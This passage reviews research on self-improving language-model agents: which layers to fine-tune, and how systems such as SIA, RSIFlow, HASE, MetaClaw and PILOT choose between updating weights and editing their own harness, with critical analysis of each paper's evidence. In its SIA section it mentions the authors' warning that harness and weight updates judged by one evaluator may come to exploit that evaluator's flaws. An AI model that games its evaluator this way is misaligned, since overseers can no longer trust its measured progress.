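*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best layers to retrain depend on what has changed in the data. For corrupted images, retraining the first block of layers worked best, with 82.8% accuracy against 79.9% for retraining every layer. When the labels changed but the images did not, retraining the last layer worked best, with 93.8% against 85.9%.

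Finding the best block meant trying each one, so Lee and colleagues also tested shortcuts that need only one training run. A rule that favours layers with large gradients relative to their weights matched or beat full retraining on all seven datasets, but fell short of the best single block on six. Another rule, which freezes layers with noisy gradients, scored 17.3% on the changed labels, far worse than full retraining.

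### Designed rules for language models

Much of the recent work on language models uses designed rules and chooses larger units than single weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million memory slots. (These slots are weights inside the model, unlike the records in an agent's memory.) Each piece of text activates a small fraction of the slots, and the method updates only those that the new text uses unusually often. A slot's score is

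(its share of all slot uses in the new batch) × log[ (*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1) ],

where *B* is the number of background batches of general text and *b* is the number of those that use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that all of them use scores 0 and stays frozen. A slot that accounts for 1% of uses in the new batch and appears in only nine background batches scores about 0.046.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating at most 500 slots per step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices. Part of the advantage came from using a different optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, but the method also caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimizer. The tests covered facts, which an agent could often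 look up instead.

The best scoring rule may depend on the data. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with one based on how surprising a slot's use is. In a smaller model, the original score preserved old knowledge better on one of two sets of questions, and the new score worked better on the other.

Other rules start by estimating what the model needs to keep. In *FGGM*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose which weights to protect using Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Their method retained general abilities 9.6% better, in relative terms, than ordinary fine-tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) instead blocks changes along the strongest directions in each weight matrix, so it restricts combinations of weights rather than individual ones.

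*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words or word fragments that are missing from the new training text. Every training step slightly pushes down the weights that let the model produce them, and a widely used optimizer amplifies these small pushes into full-sized changes. Correcting this during training removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable test settings, without harming new learning. Repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so an operator has to protect them before the update.

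*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) separately trained each of 160 locations in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that nearly any of them could store a new fact. The locations differed in how well the new knowledge generalised and how well the model kept its other abilities. An outer objective that tests only whether the model has learned the fact would therefore be a poor guide to which location to update.

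### Models that learn where to update

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learns to choose which layers to update for each correction. A small network takes the gradients produced by the new fact as input and selects half of the eligible layers. Its reward is the result of updating those layers minus the result of updating all of them. After 8,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the corrected facts was 82.1%, only slightly higher than the 81.4% for a similar method without selection. The gain was larger on unrelated questions (48.4% against 42.7%) and on the earliest corrections (75.2% against 70.7%). When layers were chosen at random during both training and editing, accuracy on unrelated questions was only 33.6%, so the benefit came from the choice of layers and not merely from updating fewer of them.

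*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training examples and, in some tasks, picks settings such as the step size, but does not choose which weights to change. An outer loop fine-tunes the model on each proposal, tests the result, and trains the model to make more proposals like the ones that helped. Accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. On a small set of visual puzzles that the researchers had selected as solvable, 72.5% of proposals led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before this training.

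Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, combined the two ideas in SCoL, in which a language model names up to 10 of its own 28 layers to update. During training, the system tries ten lists of layers for each passage, keeps the best resulting model, and trains the original model to prefer the better lists. The reward is

(accuracy on the new passage) − λ × (average loss of accuracy on earlier passages),

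where λ sets how much forgetting counts. The researchers then fed the trained model 100 new passages in sequence:

| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always update the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL, λ = 0 | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL, λ = 1 | 35.4% | 20.5% |

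The learned choice improved immediate learning, but the model retained almost no more than it did under the fixed rule. In both cases, the updated model was worse than the original at answering questions about the earlier passages. The choices also became less varied with more training. After two rounds, the two versions of SCoL produced 82 and 85 different lists of layers for 100 passages, but after four rounds they produced only 5 and 33.

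In *GradReason* (2026), a language model runs the outer loop of another network's training. At intervals it inspects that network's weights and recent gradients, runs its own analysis, scores up to eight candidate states on validation data, and submits a program for the next stage of training. The language model can reason about evidence that a mask would reduce to one score per weight, but the designers still set its budget and the test it has to pass.

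### The designer's control over the choice

In these systems, the designer sets the outer objective, and the learned mask or selector selects which weights to change under that objective. If the designer of the two-weight network had measured the outer loss on the practice data, the same rule would have opened both switches. The network would then have reached a loss of 0 on the practice data but 0.5 on the true values. SCoL's λ has a similar effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the final accuracy on earlier passages by about six points.

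Designers also set the options, fixing the number of layers in HiEdit and the maximum in SCoL. In *GradLev* (2026), designers of models that learn as they read can choose a subset of weights to keep adapting after release and fix the rest. If the shop used a mask to select which of its agent's weights to train, and the outer objective tested only refund requests, nothing would protect the weights that handle exchanges.

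### Why the method does not extend to memory, tools and code

The mask rule relies on gradients for every weight, which one backward calculation through the network produces, even for weights that the mask has frozen. The rule could therefore identify that *w*₁ should open while both switches were closed. No single calculation produces gradients for the shop's refund record, its courier tool and the model's weights together. The tool's date code may not run with only half of an edit applied, so the agent's success rate has no gradient with respect to that code. To learn whether changing the tool would help, somebody has to write a new version and run the agent with it.

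A failed trial is also harder to interpret, because the selector may have picked the wrong part, or picked the right part and received a bad edit. The weights have gradients, but these cannot determine whether to update the weights or another part. A large gradient on requests with wrong dates shows that training could change the model's output, even when the fault is in the tool.

The outer objective does carry over, and so does learning by trial and error, which SEAL already uses because its reward has no usable derivative. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle propose any code as a change to itself, including changes to the software around it. In practice, that study and SEAL both limit proposals to training data and settings, because the wider range is hard to build and evaluate.

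Trials take a lot of time even when the selector chooses only among weights. One round of SCoL's training uses 500 trial updates, ten for each of 50 passages, and takes about 4.3 hours. If the shop ran 500 trials and replayed its week of 1,000 requests after each, the agent would have to handle 500,000 requests for one round of learning.

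## Choosing between the weights and the software around them

Several systems published in 2026 can update both an agent's weights and its harness. Some follow a fixed order, some let a prompted model choose which to update after each run, and a few use a selector that learns from the results of earlier updates. Their scores depend on both which part is updated and how good the edit is, so a rising score does not prove that the selector chose well. In the shop, for example, a good repair to the courier tool could raise the score by fixing up to 30 requests, even though a new memory record could have fixed 60.

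### Fixed alternation

*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) updates the harness and then the weights in every round. A meta-agent reads the failed runs and attributes each failure to the harness's planning, its actions (including tools) or its memory. It then writes several revised harnesses and tests them on growing batches of tasks, dropping the weaker ones until two remain. For each of these, the system trains a small add-on to the weights, using successful runs from the same tests. The meta-agent has no category for faults in the model, so the system trains the weights every time, whether or not they caused any failures.

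With a 4-billion-parameter model, three rounds gave these scores on a test of tool use (ToolHop) and a test of questions that require several searches (SearchQA):

| Updates | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Weights only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Harness only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Harness updates alone produced most of the gain on both tests. On ToolHop, the gains from updating only the harness and only the weights add up to 14.9 points, but updating both gained only 11.8, so the two kinds of update partly fixed the same problems. There was no such overlap on SearchQA.

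The harness and the weights also adapted to each other. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, the original pair scored 69.3% and the final pair 77.2%. The final harness averaged 71.9% with weights from earlier stages, and the final weights averaged 71.1% with earlier harnesses. The percentages suggest a test of 114 tasks, so these mismatched pairs would have solved six or seven fewer tasks on average than the final pair. An operator who rolled back only the harness could therefore also lose much of the benefit of the training.

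*Co-Harness* uses a similar order. A critic model repairs the harness over five passes, and the system then fine-tunes the task agent's model on successful runs with the repaired harness. Averaged over two models and three sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 58.5% after an initial harness repair, 73.5% after one full round and 78.9% after two. A human-designed harness reached 54.2% without training. Each full round changed both the harness and the weights, and the experiment never trained the weights alone, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

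Updating an agent's parts in a fixed order can stop too early or update the wrong part. Co-Harness ends the process when no harness repair passes its tests, even if more training would still help. In the second round, the smaller model's accuracy on one set of problems rose only from 84.0% to 84.7%, and the paper suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the model. A selector that could skip the harness might have continued with training alone.

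Updating the weights does not guarantee that a lesson ends up in them. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) reports that when a model has the harness's rules in its input during reinforcement learning, the knowledge stays in the harness. It contrasts this with earlier work in which fine-tuning on an agent's best runs moved the harness's gain into the weights. If training moved the shop's refund period into the weights, editing the memory record might no longer be enough to change the agent's answers.

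### SIA and the prompted selector

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed order by letting a language model choose what to update. One model writes an initial harness from a description of the task. The task agent, which runs on gpt-oss-120b, then attempts the task while the system records its prompts, tool calls and answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads this record, the scores and the harness's code, then chooses either to rewrite the harness and leave the weights unchanged, or to keep the harness and train a LoRA adapter. If it chooses training, it also selects the reinforcement-learning method. The loop repeats until the budget runs out.

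Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on three tasks. In the first, LawBench, the agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and picks one of 191 charges. In the second, it writes a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, to speed up part of a protein-structure model, and the score is 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. In the third, it fills in missing values in measurements of gene activity (RNA) in single cells, and a perfect score is 1.

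| Task | Start | After harness updates | After both kinds | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU kernel (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| RNA data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Adding weight updates produced large gains, especially for the kernel, whose running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. These gains are weaker evidence of the selector's value. SIA can switch between updating the harness and updating the weights at any step, but on all three tasks it began with the harness and moved to the weights when harness gains stalled. A simple rule with a threshold for "stalled" could have made the same choices.

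The experiment also has no weights-only arm. It shows that training helped after the harness edits had stopped helping, but it doesn't show whether those edits were needed first or whether switching earlier would have saved time.

The RNA task shows how easily a poor update can be mistaken for a poor choice of what to update. After the first weight update, the model wrote two lines of code that rounded the estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers. No harness update had included those lines, and Hebbar and colleagues present them as knowledge that no harness edit supplied. But an engineer could have added the lines to the harness, or an instruction to round the counts, so they were missing because the meta-agent failed to propose the change, not because of a limit of the harness.

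A more serious problem is that the LawBench model may have been trained on its test cases. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, but the paper describes the training runs as scripts "executed against the test split". If the rewards came from those runs, 70.1% overstates the model's accuracy on new cases. The kernel and RNA tasks have no separate training set because the aim is to find one good solution to a fixed problem. SIA's results are therefore weak evidence about how well an agent would handle the shop's requests next week.

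Hebbar and colleagues describe their selector as relying on a frozen model's prior judgement. They propose training it by reinforcement learning across many tasks, so that it learns from what it saw, what it chose and what happened. (They also warn that harness and weight updates judged by the same evaluator may come to exploit its flaws together.)

### RSIFlow and the selector that keeps records

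Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSIFlow*, have a meta-agent learn from past updates by writing records for itself. They describe the system in round *t* as a pair of agents:

*X*ₜ = (*T*ₜ, *M*ₜ), where *T*ₜ = (θₜ, *H*ₜ, *A*ₜ) and *M*ₜ = (φ, *H*ₜᴹᵉᵗᵃ).

The task agent *T* consists of its weights θ, its harness *H* and its current outputs *A*, such as a program it has written. The meta-agent *M* has fixed weights φ, so everything it learns goes into its own harness.

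In each round, the meta-agent chooses whether to fine-tune the task agent on successful runs, edit the task agent's harness, or guide the task agent in revising its outputs. Revising an output corrects the program for one task but leaves the task agent unchanged for the next. Only the meta-agent's advice on how to make such corrections carries over.

Each round uses 600 training tasks and allows two attempts at an update. The system keeps the first working candidate that scores higher than the current agent, however small the gain. The meta-agent then compares runs before and after each attempt, including the failed attempts, and stores what it has learned in skill records of the form

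*k* = (Ω, *a*, ρ, Γ, *r̂*, *E*).

Here Ω is the condition under which the record applies, *a* the target, ρ the procedure, Γ what the update must leave unchanged, *r̂* the expected effect and *E* the evidence for and against it. One record applies when a task requires source code but the agent submits prose or a program's output. Its procedure adds a check on the submission's form and leaves the model, tools and budget unchanged. The record includes a warning against using this check when the fault is in the algorithm. Its evidence is a rise from 106 to 148 successes on 600 training tasks.

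To find relevant records, the system counts the words that a record shares with a description of the current problem, and gives extra weight to words that name the error:

score = (shared words) + 3 × (shared words that name the error).

A record that shares five words with the description, two of which name the error, scores 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. This score affects which records the meta-agent reads, but it does not estimate the benefit of choosing any target. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the main experiments, makes the choice after reading the records and the latest failures. More general records help it compare targets. One such record recommends revising an output for a local defect, editing the harness for a recurring execution fault, and training the model for a recurring gap in ability if suitable data exist.

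Zhang and colleagues followed one agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter model, through five rounds. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of coding, tool use and search questions, with 744 test tasks in all:

| Round | Target | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 37.49% |
| 1 | Harness | Check the form of submissions | 32.23% |
| 2 | Harness | Require evidence that an operation succeeded | 38.04% |
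| 3 | Weights | Train on 3,798 model calls from successful runs | 45.46% |
| 4 | Weights | Train on 5,397 such calls | 47.11% |
| 5 | Outputs | Revise answers using feedback | 51.21% |

The paper reports an improvement of 18.98 points, measured from the end of round 1. The untouched agent scored higher than the agent did after round 1, so the improvement over the untouched agent is 13.72 points. In round 1, the submission check gained 42 successes on the training tasks, and the meta-agent recorded the check as a success. But the average score on the test benchmarks, which contain different tasks, fell by more than five points. A selector that learns from the training score alone would not detect that drop.

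### What the freedom to choose added

To measure the value of choosing, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of RSIFlow in which the meta-agent always updated the same target but still learned from its results. In another version, the meta-agent could choose the target freely but kept no lessons between rounds.

| Version | Code | Tool use | Search questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 48.25 | 29.70 | 34.52 | 37.49 |
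| Always weights | 50.31 | 32.15 | 44.73 | 42.40 |
| Always outputs | 52.34 | 30.69 | 52.57 | 45.20 |
| Always harness | 63.42 | 32.93 | 44.89 | 47.08 |
| Free choice, no learning | 56.73 | 29.70 | 49.98 | 45.47 |
| Free choice with learning | 67.29 | 33.63 | 52.72 | 51.21 |

Free choice with learning beat the best single target by 4.13 points. An operator who runs a coding agent does not have to use the same target as one who runs a search agent, though. If each had picked the best fixed target for the job, which means the harness for code and tool use and the outputs for search questions, the average would have been

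(63.42 + 32.93 + 52.57) / 3 = 49.64.

In that comparison, flexible choice scored about 1.6 points higher. Most of the gain came from code, where the lead was 3.87 points, compared with 0.70 for tool use and 0.15 for search questions. The comparison slightly favors the fixed targets, because the winners among them were chosen using the test scores. But the paper gives only one score per version, and a 1.6-point difference could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

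The timing of the gains also weakens the case for free choice. Before round 5, its last, the freely choosing system scored 47.11, almost exactly the harness-only version's final score. Its whole lead came from round 5, which let the agent revise each test answer before submitting it, using signals such as format and length errors but not the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues state that all methods had the same budget per task, but they did not test a harness-only agent with the same final revision step, and that agent might have done just as well.

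The meta-agent's learning appears to matter more than its freedom to choose what to update. Learning raised the freely choosing system's average by 5.74 points, and the harness-only version with learning beat the freely choosing version without it. Testing a harness-only version without learning would show how much a prompted model's choices help before the meta-agent has learned anything.

### Better choices or better updates

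Zhang and colleagues write the meta-agent's decision as a product of two probabilities:

π(*a*, δ | *z*, *K*) = π(*a* | *z*, *K*) × π(δ | *a*, *z*, *K*),

where *z* is the diagnosis and *K* the set of relevant records. The factor π(*a* | *z*, *K*) is the choice of target *a*, and π(δ | *a*, *z*, *K*) is the choice of a particular change δ to that target. Experience could improve either.

A separate experiment helps to distinguish them. Five successive versions of the meta-agent each started from the same untouched task agent and improved it:

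| Meta-agent version | Target chosen | Code | Tool use | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harness | 48.30 | 30.40 | 44.62 |
| 1 | Harness | 46.32 | 31.16 | 45.04 |
| 2 | Weights | 67.90 | 31.51 | 43.99 |
| 3 | Outputs | 67.08 | 31.83 | 50.58 |
| 4 | Harness | 68.86 | 30.84 | 54.13 |

Versions 0 and 4 both chose the harness, but their code scores differ by more than 20 points, so the difference must come from the edits. Versions 2, 3 and 4 chose three different targets and ended within two points of one another on code. In that domain, how well the meta-agent carried out the update mattered far more than which part it changed.

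The average for version 4 is 51.28, slightly above the 51.21 that the main system reached after five rounds and three kinds of target. A good harness edit apparently improved the original agent about as much as the whole sequence did. The earlier rounds were still useful, because version 4 had learned from four of them. It may therefore have been able to combine the right fixes from the start, such as a submission check and a check that operations had succeeded. If so, the sequence may have been valuable mainly for the lessons it gave the meta-agent.

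Version 2 reached 67.90 on code by updating the weights, but the version of RSIFlow that always updated the weights reached only 50.31 after five rounds, even though the meta-agent could learn and the target was the same in both cases. These scores call for caution, because the gap may come from differences in the training data or results may vary a lot between runs.

The experiment doesn't show whether the later versions chose better targets, because no version tried the targets it didn't choose. Version 2 might have scored even higher by editing the harness. Trying all three targets for each of the five versions would have required 15 updates instead of five and shown how often the chosen target was the best.

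The model behind the meta-agent also affects the result. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, the score rose from 43.90% after the first round to 68.29% after the fifth with GPT-5.6 Sol as the meta-agent, from 42.07% to 53.66% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 44.51% to 49.39% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A stronger model could help by choosing better targets or by making better changes. For harness edits alone, the evidence that a strong model is needed is mixed. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* cites work in which a 9-billion-parameter model wrote harness updates as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

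### Reinforcement learning and the decision to edit

A selector can also learn through its weights. Luo, Huang and colleagues built HASE (*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, 2026), in which one 8-billion-parameter model both does the task and edits its own harness. At each step, the model can submit an answer, inspect a file, or rewrite part of the harness, such as the code that retrieves similar cases. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the results.

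The reward depends on the answer the model submits with the edited harness, not on the edit to these parts itself. In a task that involved diagnosing a disease from a description of symptoms, a correct answer earned 1 on the first attempt and 0.5 on the second. In one run, the model first diagnosed pneumonia after the retrieval code returned irrelevant cases. It rewrote the code to look for overlapping symptoms, found cases of dengue and typhoid, and correctly answered dengue.

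When the model edits its harness, the edit initially affects only the current run. At the end of each training phase, a fixed program, rather than the model, tests promising edits on 50 validation cases and saves the best one for later runs.

The resulting agent identified 86.98% of diseases correctly, compared with 86.8% for a system that used a 120-billion-parameter model and a harness written by Claude Code. The difference is less than one of the 212 test cases, so the two performed about equally. Matching a much larger model is notable because the same small model scored 59.4% with five examples and no HASE. The comparison did not test the trained weights with the original harness, so it does not show how much the harness edits contributed.

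In HASE, the model learns whether to answer now or edit the harness first. It does not learn whether a failure calls for new weights or a new harness, because the weights change throughout training whatever the model does. The number of edits per training case rose from 1.14 in the first phase to 2.38 in the second, then stayed close to that level. The model also inspected files about 12 times as often as before. These averages show that it learned to inspect and edit more, but not whether it saved its edits for the cases that needed them.

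A comparison on a geometry problem supports training the weights as well. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. After repairs to a faulty scoring program, HASE reached 0.036 with training and 0.022 with its weights frozen. The comparison covers only one problem, but it isolates the effect of training more clearly than SIA's results do.

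Like *Harness-R1*, *Evo²* (2026) trains a model to propose harness edits, based on the outcomes of those edits. It keeps the model that does the tasks fixed, so any change in the task score comes from the harness.

### Tracing a failure to the right part

Like the shop's date errors, many failures have more than one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that submits an invalid program. The harness may lack a check on submissions, the model may lack the ability to solve the problem, or the program may contain a single mistake that the agent could correct.

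Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, study a smaller version of this problem. Their system leaves the weights alone and sorts lessons from past runs into four parts of an agent's skills:

- *Meta* holds rules for planning, monitoring and checking a whole task.
- *Experience* holds advice for particular situations.
- *Tool* holds guidance on using particular tools.
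- *Script* holds programs that the agent can reuse.

A single spreadsheet task could produce a lesson for each part of the agent. It might learn to inspect the workbook before acting, to check units before comparing figures, to use a software library that preserves formulas, and to automate a repeated sort with a script.

The system first removes clutter from the record of a run. It then analyses successful runs for behaviour worth keeping, and failed runs for the decisive error and the smallest correction that the record supports. It stores each proposed lesson with the lines of the record that support it, and leaves the cause unresolved if the evidence does not establish one. After discarding vague or redundant lessons, it assigns each of the rest to one part of the agent, or to two if the evidence supports both. Each part has its own update method. New scripts, for example, have to pass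 tests before the agent can use them.

To test whether this sorting helps, Zhao and colleagues gave the same lessons to a version with one undivided skill. In another version they kept the four parts but updated them all in the same way. The scores below are for an agent based on the model GLM-5.2:

| Version | Spreadsheets | Software repair | Business workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 24.0 | 60.2 | 20.8 |
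| Same lessons, one undivided skill | 25.8 | 62.6 | 24.3 |
| Four parts, one update method | 27.1 | 65.4 | 28.0 |
| Full system | 30.7 | 68.4 | 32.9 |

When the lessons all went into one undivided skill, they produced less than a third of the full gain. Merging the parts also removed their separate update methods, so sorting the lessons explains only some of the difference. Dividing the lessons but updating every part the same way added 1.3 to 3.7 points, and the separate methods added another 3.0 to 4.9. This is still unusually direct evidence that where a lesson goes matters, because the lessons themselves were the same, but it covers only choices within the harness.

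How often an agent uses a part is a poor guide to the part's value. On the spreadsheet test, the agent loaded scripts in only 6% of tasks, but removing them lowered the score by 8.0 points, more than those tasks alone could account for. The agent sees a short description of each part even when it doesn't load the part, which may explain some of the excess. Some may also be due to chance.

None of this establishes how accurate the diagnoses are. For Co-Harness, two experts independently labelled the causes of 200 failures, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even experts disagreed about some causes, though they had only 90 minutes, or 27 seconds per failure. The paper doesn't report how closely the critic model's diagnoses matched those labels. Testing each repair can filter out many wrong diagnoses, but it cannot reveal a better target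 that the critic overlooked.

The shop's faults would be difficult for these methods. Co-Harness has no separate label for an outdated record, but its "memory overflow" category also covers stale memory, so it could include the refund failures. But unless the feedback mentioned the 14-day limit, the critic would have no evidence against the rule, and Zhao and colleagues' system would probably leave the cause unresolved. That system's Tool part holds advice about tools rather than their code, so it would probably store the usual workaround for the date fault instead of repairing it.

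### The evidence on selection itself

Zhang and colleagues also ran HarnessForge and SIA on their own six benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of selector with two sizes of model:

| System | How it chooses | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessForge | Fixed order | 41.24 | 52.95 |
| SIA | Prompted model | 45.15 | 56.04 |
| RSIFlow | Prompted model that learns from records | 51.21 | 59.95 |

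The ranking is the same for both models, and SIA's 45.15 is close to the 45.47 that RSIFlow scored without learning. But the systems also differ in how they edit harnesses and train weights, and only RSIFlow could revise outputs. Updating more parts does not necessarily produce a better agent. With the smaller model, MermaidFlow, which changes only the harness, scored 43.59 and beat HarnessForge.

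A fairer test would hold the updates constant. In each round, a meta-agent would prepare one candidate for each target, and the researchers would score all of them. They could then measure a selector's regret, which is the gap between the best candidate and the one it chose:

regret = maxₐ *J*(*a*) − *J*(*a*ₛ),

where *J*(*a*) is the score after the update to target *a*, and *a*ₛ is the selector's choice. Suppose that in the shop the candidate for the memory record fixes 60 requests, the one for the courier tool fixes 30 and the fine-tuned model fixes 5 on balance. A selector that picks the tool then has a regret of 30 requests. If the tool edit is so poor that it fixes nothing, the regret of picking it rises to 60, but the regret of picking memory is still zero. Unlike a comparison of final scores, this method gives every selector the same candidates, so a better editor cannot make one selector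 look better than another.

None of the systems above reports such a test. The closest estimate of the value of flexible choice is RSIFlow's 1.6 points, which includes the benefit of revising answers at the end. Two harness edits in the same study differed by 20 points, so an operator with limited time would probably gain more from better diagnosis and better edits than from a more elaborate selector. A simple rule of editing the harness first and training the weights when those gains stall reproduces the order that SIA's selector followed on all three of its tasks.

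## Updating an agent while people are using it

The systems in the last section learned from fixed sets of tasks, with no users waiting for answers during updates. The shop's agent serves customers at all hours. A customer might ask about a return at 10:00 and be told the limit is 30 days, then ask again at 10:10, after someone has corrected the record, and be told it is 14 days. The operator could let open conversations finish on the old version, but in this case that would only prolong the error.

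Live use also reveals faults that no benchmark covers, such as the courier tool's swapped dates. But the records of those faults go out of date once the agent changes, so the operator has to decide when to apply an update and which past conversations are still fit to learn from.

### Two speeds in MetaClaw

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts quick and slow updates on separate schedules. The system sits between a language model and OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents that run commands, edit files and connect to more than 20 messaging channels.

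The quick updates are new skills, which are short written guides. After enough runs have failed, a language model reads up to six of the failed runs and a list of existing skills, then writes new skills that would have prevented the failures. For example, one skill is to back up a file before modifying it. For each request, the system adds the most relevant skills to the model's input, so a new skill can help with the next task without interruption.

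The slow updates use reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter on a cloud service, with another model scoring the agent's responses. Training needs many scored runs and ends with a swap to the new weights. Xia and colleagues describe this interruption as brief, but the software's documentation, aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* (2026), puts it at several minutes. A scheduler therefore trains only when at least one of three signals suggests that the user is away:

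- the time falls within sleep hours that the user has entered, such as 23:00 to 07:00;
- the keyboard and mouse have been idle for a set period, 30 minutes by default;
- the user's Google Calendar shows a meeting, if the user has connected it.

If the user comes back, the system saves the partly finished batch and continues in the next idle period.

These signals show whether the user is at the computer, but the agent can be busy while the user is away. Someone in a meeting can still message it from a phone, or it may be halfway through an overnight job. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on how the user configures it. The approach suits one person's assistant better than the shop's agent, which would need a second copy of the model to answer customers during a swap.

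### Keeping stale data out of training

Training on old runs can teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose the shop's agent reads the incorrect 30-day rule in memory, repeats it and gets a low score. If someone then corrects the record, training on that run would make the model less likely to follow the record even though it is now right.

MetaClaw guards against the same problem with skills. It stamps each run with the version number of the skill library. Failures under version *g* go to the model that writes skills, which produces version *g* + 1. The system then deletes every run stamped *g* or lower from the data for weight training. Without this rule, training would penalise the model for failures that the new skills may already have fixed. (One passage in the paper allows training on runs from several skill versions, but the deletion rule would leave only the latest.)

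The rule discards successful runs too, which can hold up the slow updates. If an agent produced 40 usable runs a day and its skills changed every three days, it would never accumulate more than 120 runs, so training that needed 200 would never start. The rule also misses some stale runs, because the stamp changes only when the skills do. Correcting a memory record or repairing a tool would leave the stale runs in place. An agent with several parts that can change needs a stamp that covers all of them.

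### What MetaClaw's experiments tested

Xia and colleagues wrote 934 questions and spread them over 44 simulated workdays in two parts. Some are multiple choice. Others require a file that must pass every automatic check. The scores below are percentages:

| Model | Updates | Part 1 accuracy | Part 1 files passed | Part 2 accuracy | Part 2 files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
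| GPT-5.2 | Skills | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Skills | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Skills and weights | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |

Kimi almost matched the unmodified GPT-5.2 in Part 1 when it received both kinds of update. Skills alone did not improve its files there, where the tasks involve many interdependent steps. They helped much more in Part 2, where most files only have to follow rules about dates, names and backups. In one task, a skill taught Kimi the right date format, but the model kept leaving out a required field until its weights changed.

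The experiment never trained the weights without the skills, so it doesn't show whether weight training needed them. It also didn't compare training with and without the deletion rule, or measure how often the scheduler interrupted anyone. The case for MetaClaw's timing therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurements. The simulated feedback was also unusually helpful. After a wrong date, for example, it gave the exact format required, while a real customer might leave.

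### Correcting a run before it ends in PILOT

A new skill comes too late to help the run that failed. In *PILOT in the Loop*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to rescue a run while it is still going. They use the same model, with frozen weights, as both supervisor and worker. The supervisor gives the worker a task and stays connected while the worker runs. The worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The supervisor can read the record of the worker's actions, send guidance for its next turn, or abort the run.

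One test task was to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. The worker spent more than 20 minutes on variants whose matches kept ending in draws. The supervisor told it to find and adapt a published program instead, and the adapted program met every target.

While the worker runs, the supervisor can also save useful procedures as skills and record recurring mistakes in memory. Any worker that starts afterwards loads them, even within the same task.

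Xiao and colleagues tested PILOT on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. When every task began with fresh skills and memory, PILOT solved 71.9% with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi K2.6. The best rival harness solved 66.9% with each. The researchers read through the successful runs and credited the supervisor's guidance for 2.3% of GLM-5.1's successes and 10.6% of Kimi's. For GLM-5.1, that is about 1.7 points of the 71.9% pass rate, well short of the five-point lead. The rest of the lead may come from giving each role a shorter, more focused input, or from chance. For Kimi, the guided runs amount to 7.6 points, enough to account for the whole 4.4-point lead.

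The agent gained more in a second test, where it repeated all 89 tasks up to 20 times and carried its lessons forward. Its best score rose 14.6 points with GLM-5.1, from 66.3% to 80.9%, and 12.4 points with Kimi, from 68.5% to 80.9%. With GLM-5.1, OpenCode gained 7.9 points and Pi, the coding agent that PILOT extends, gained 2.3. All three agents started with the same skills and instruction to record what they learned.

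Each of these gains compares the first score with the best one so far, which tends to be higher by chance even if an agent learns nothing. The rivals' gains were measured the same way, so luck is unlikely to explain PILOT's lead over them. But the size of PILOT's gains also depends on the starting score. PILOT had earlier scored higher with fresh skills and memory than it did in the first round of this test, and measured from those earlier scores, it gained 9.0 and 9.6 points.

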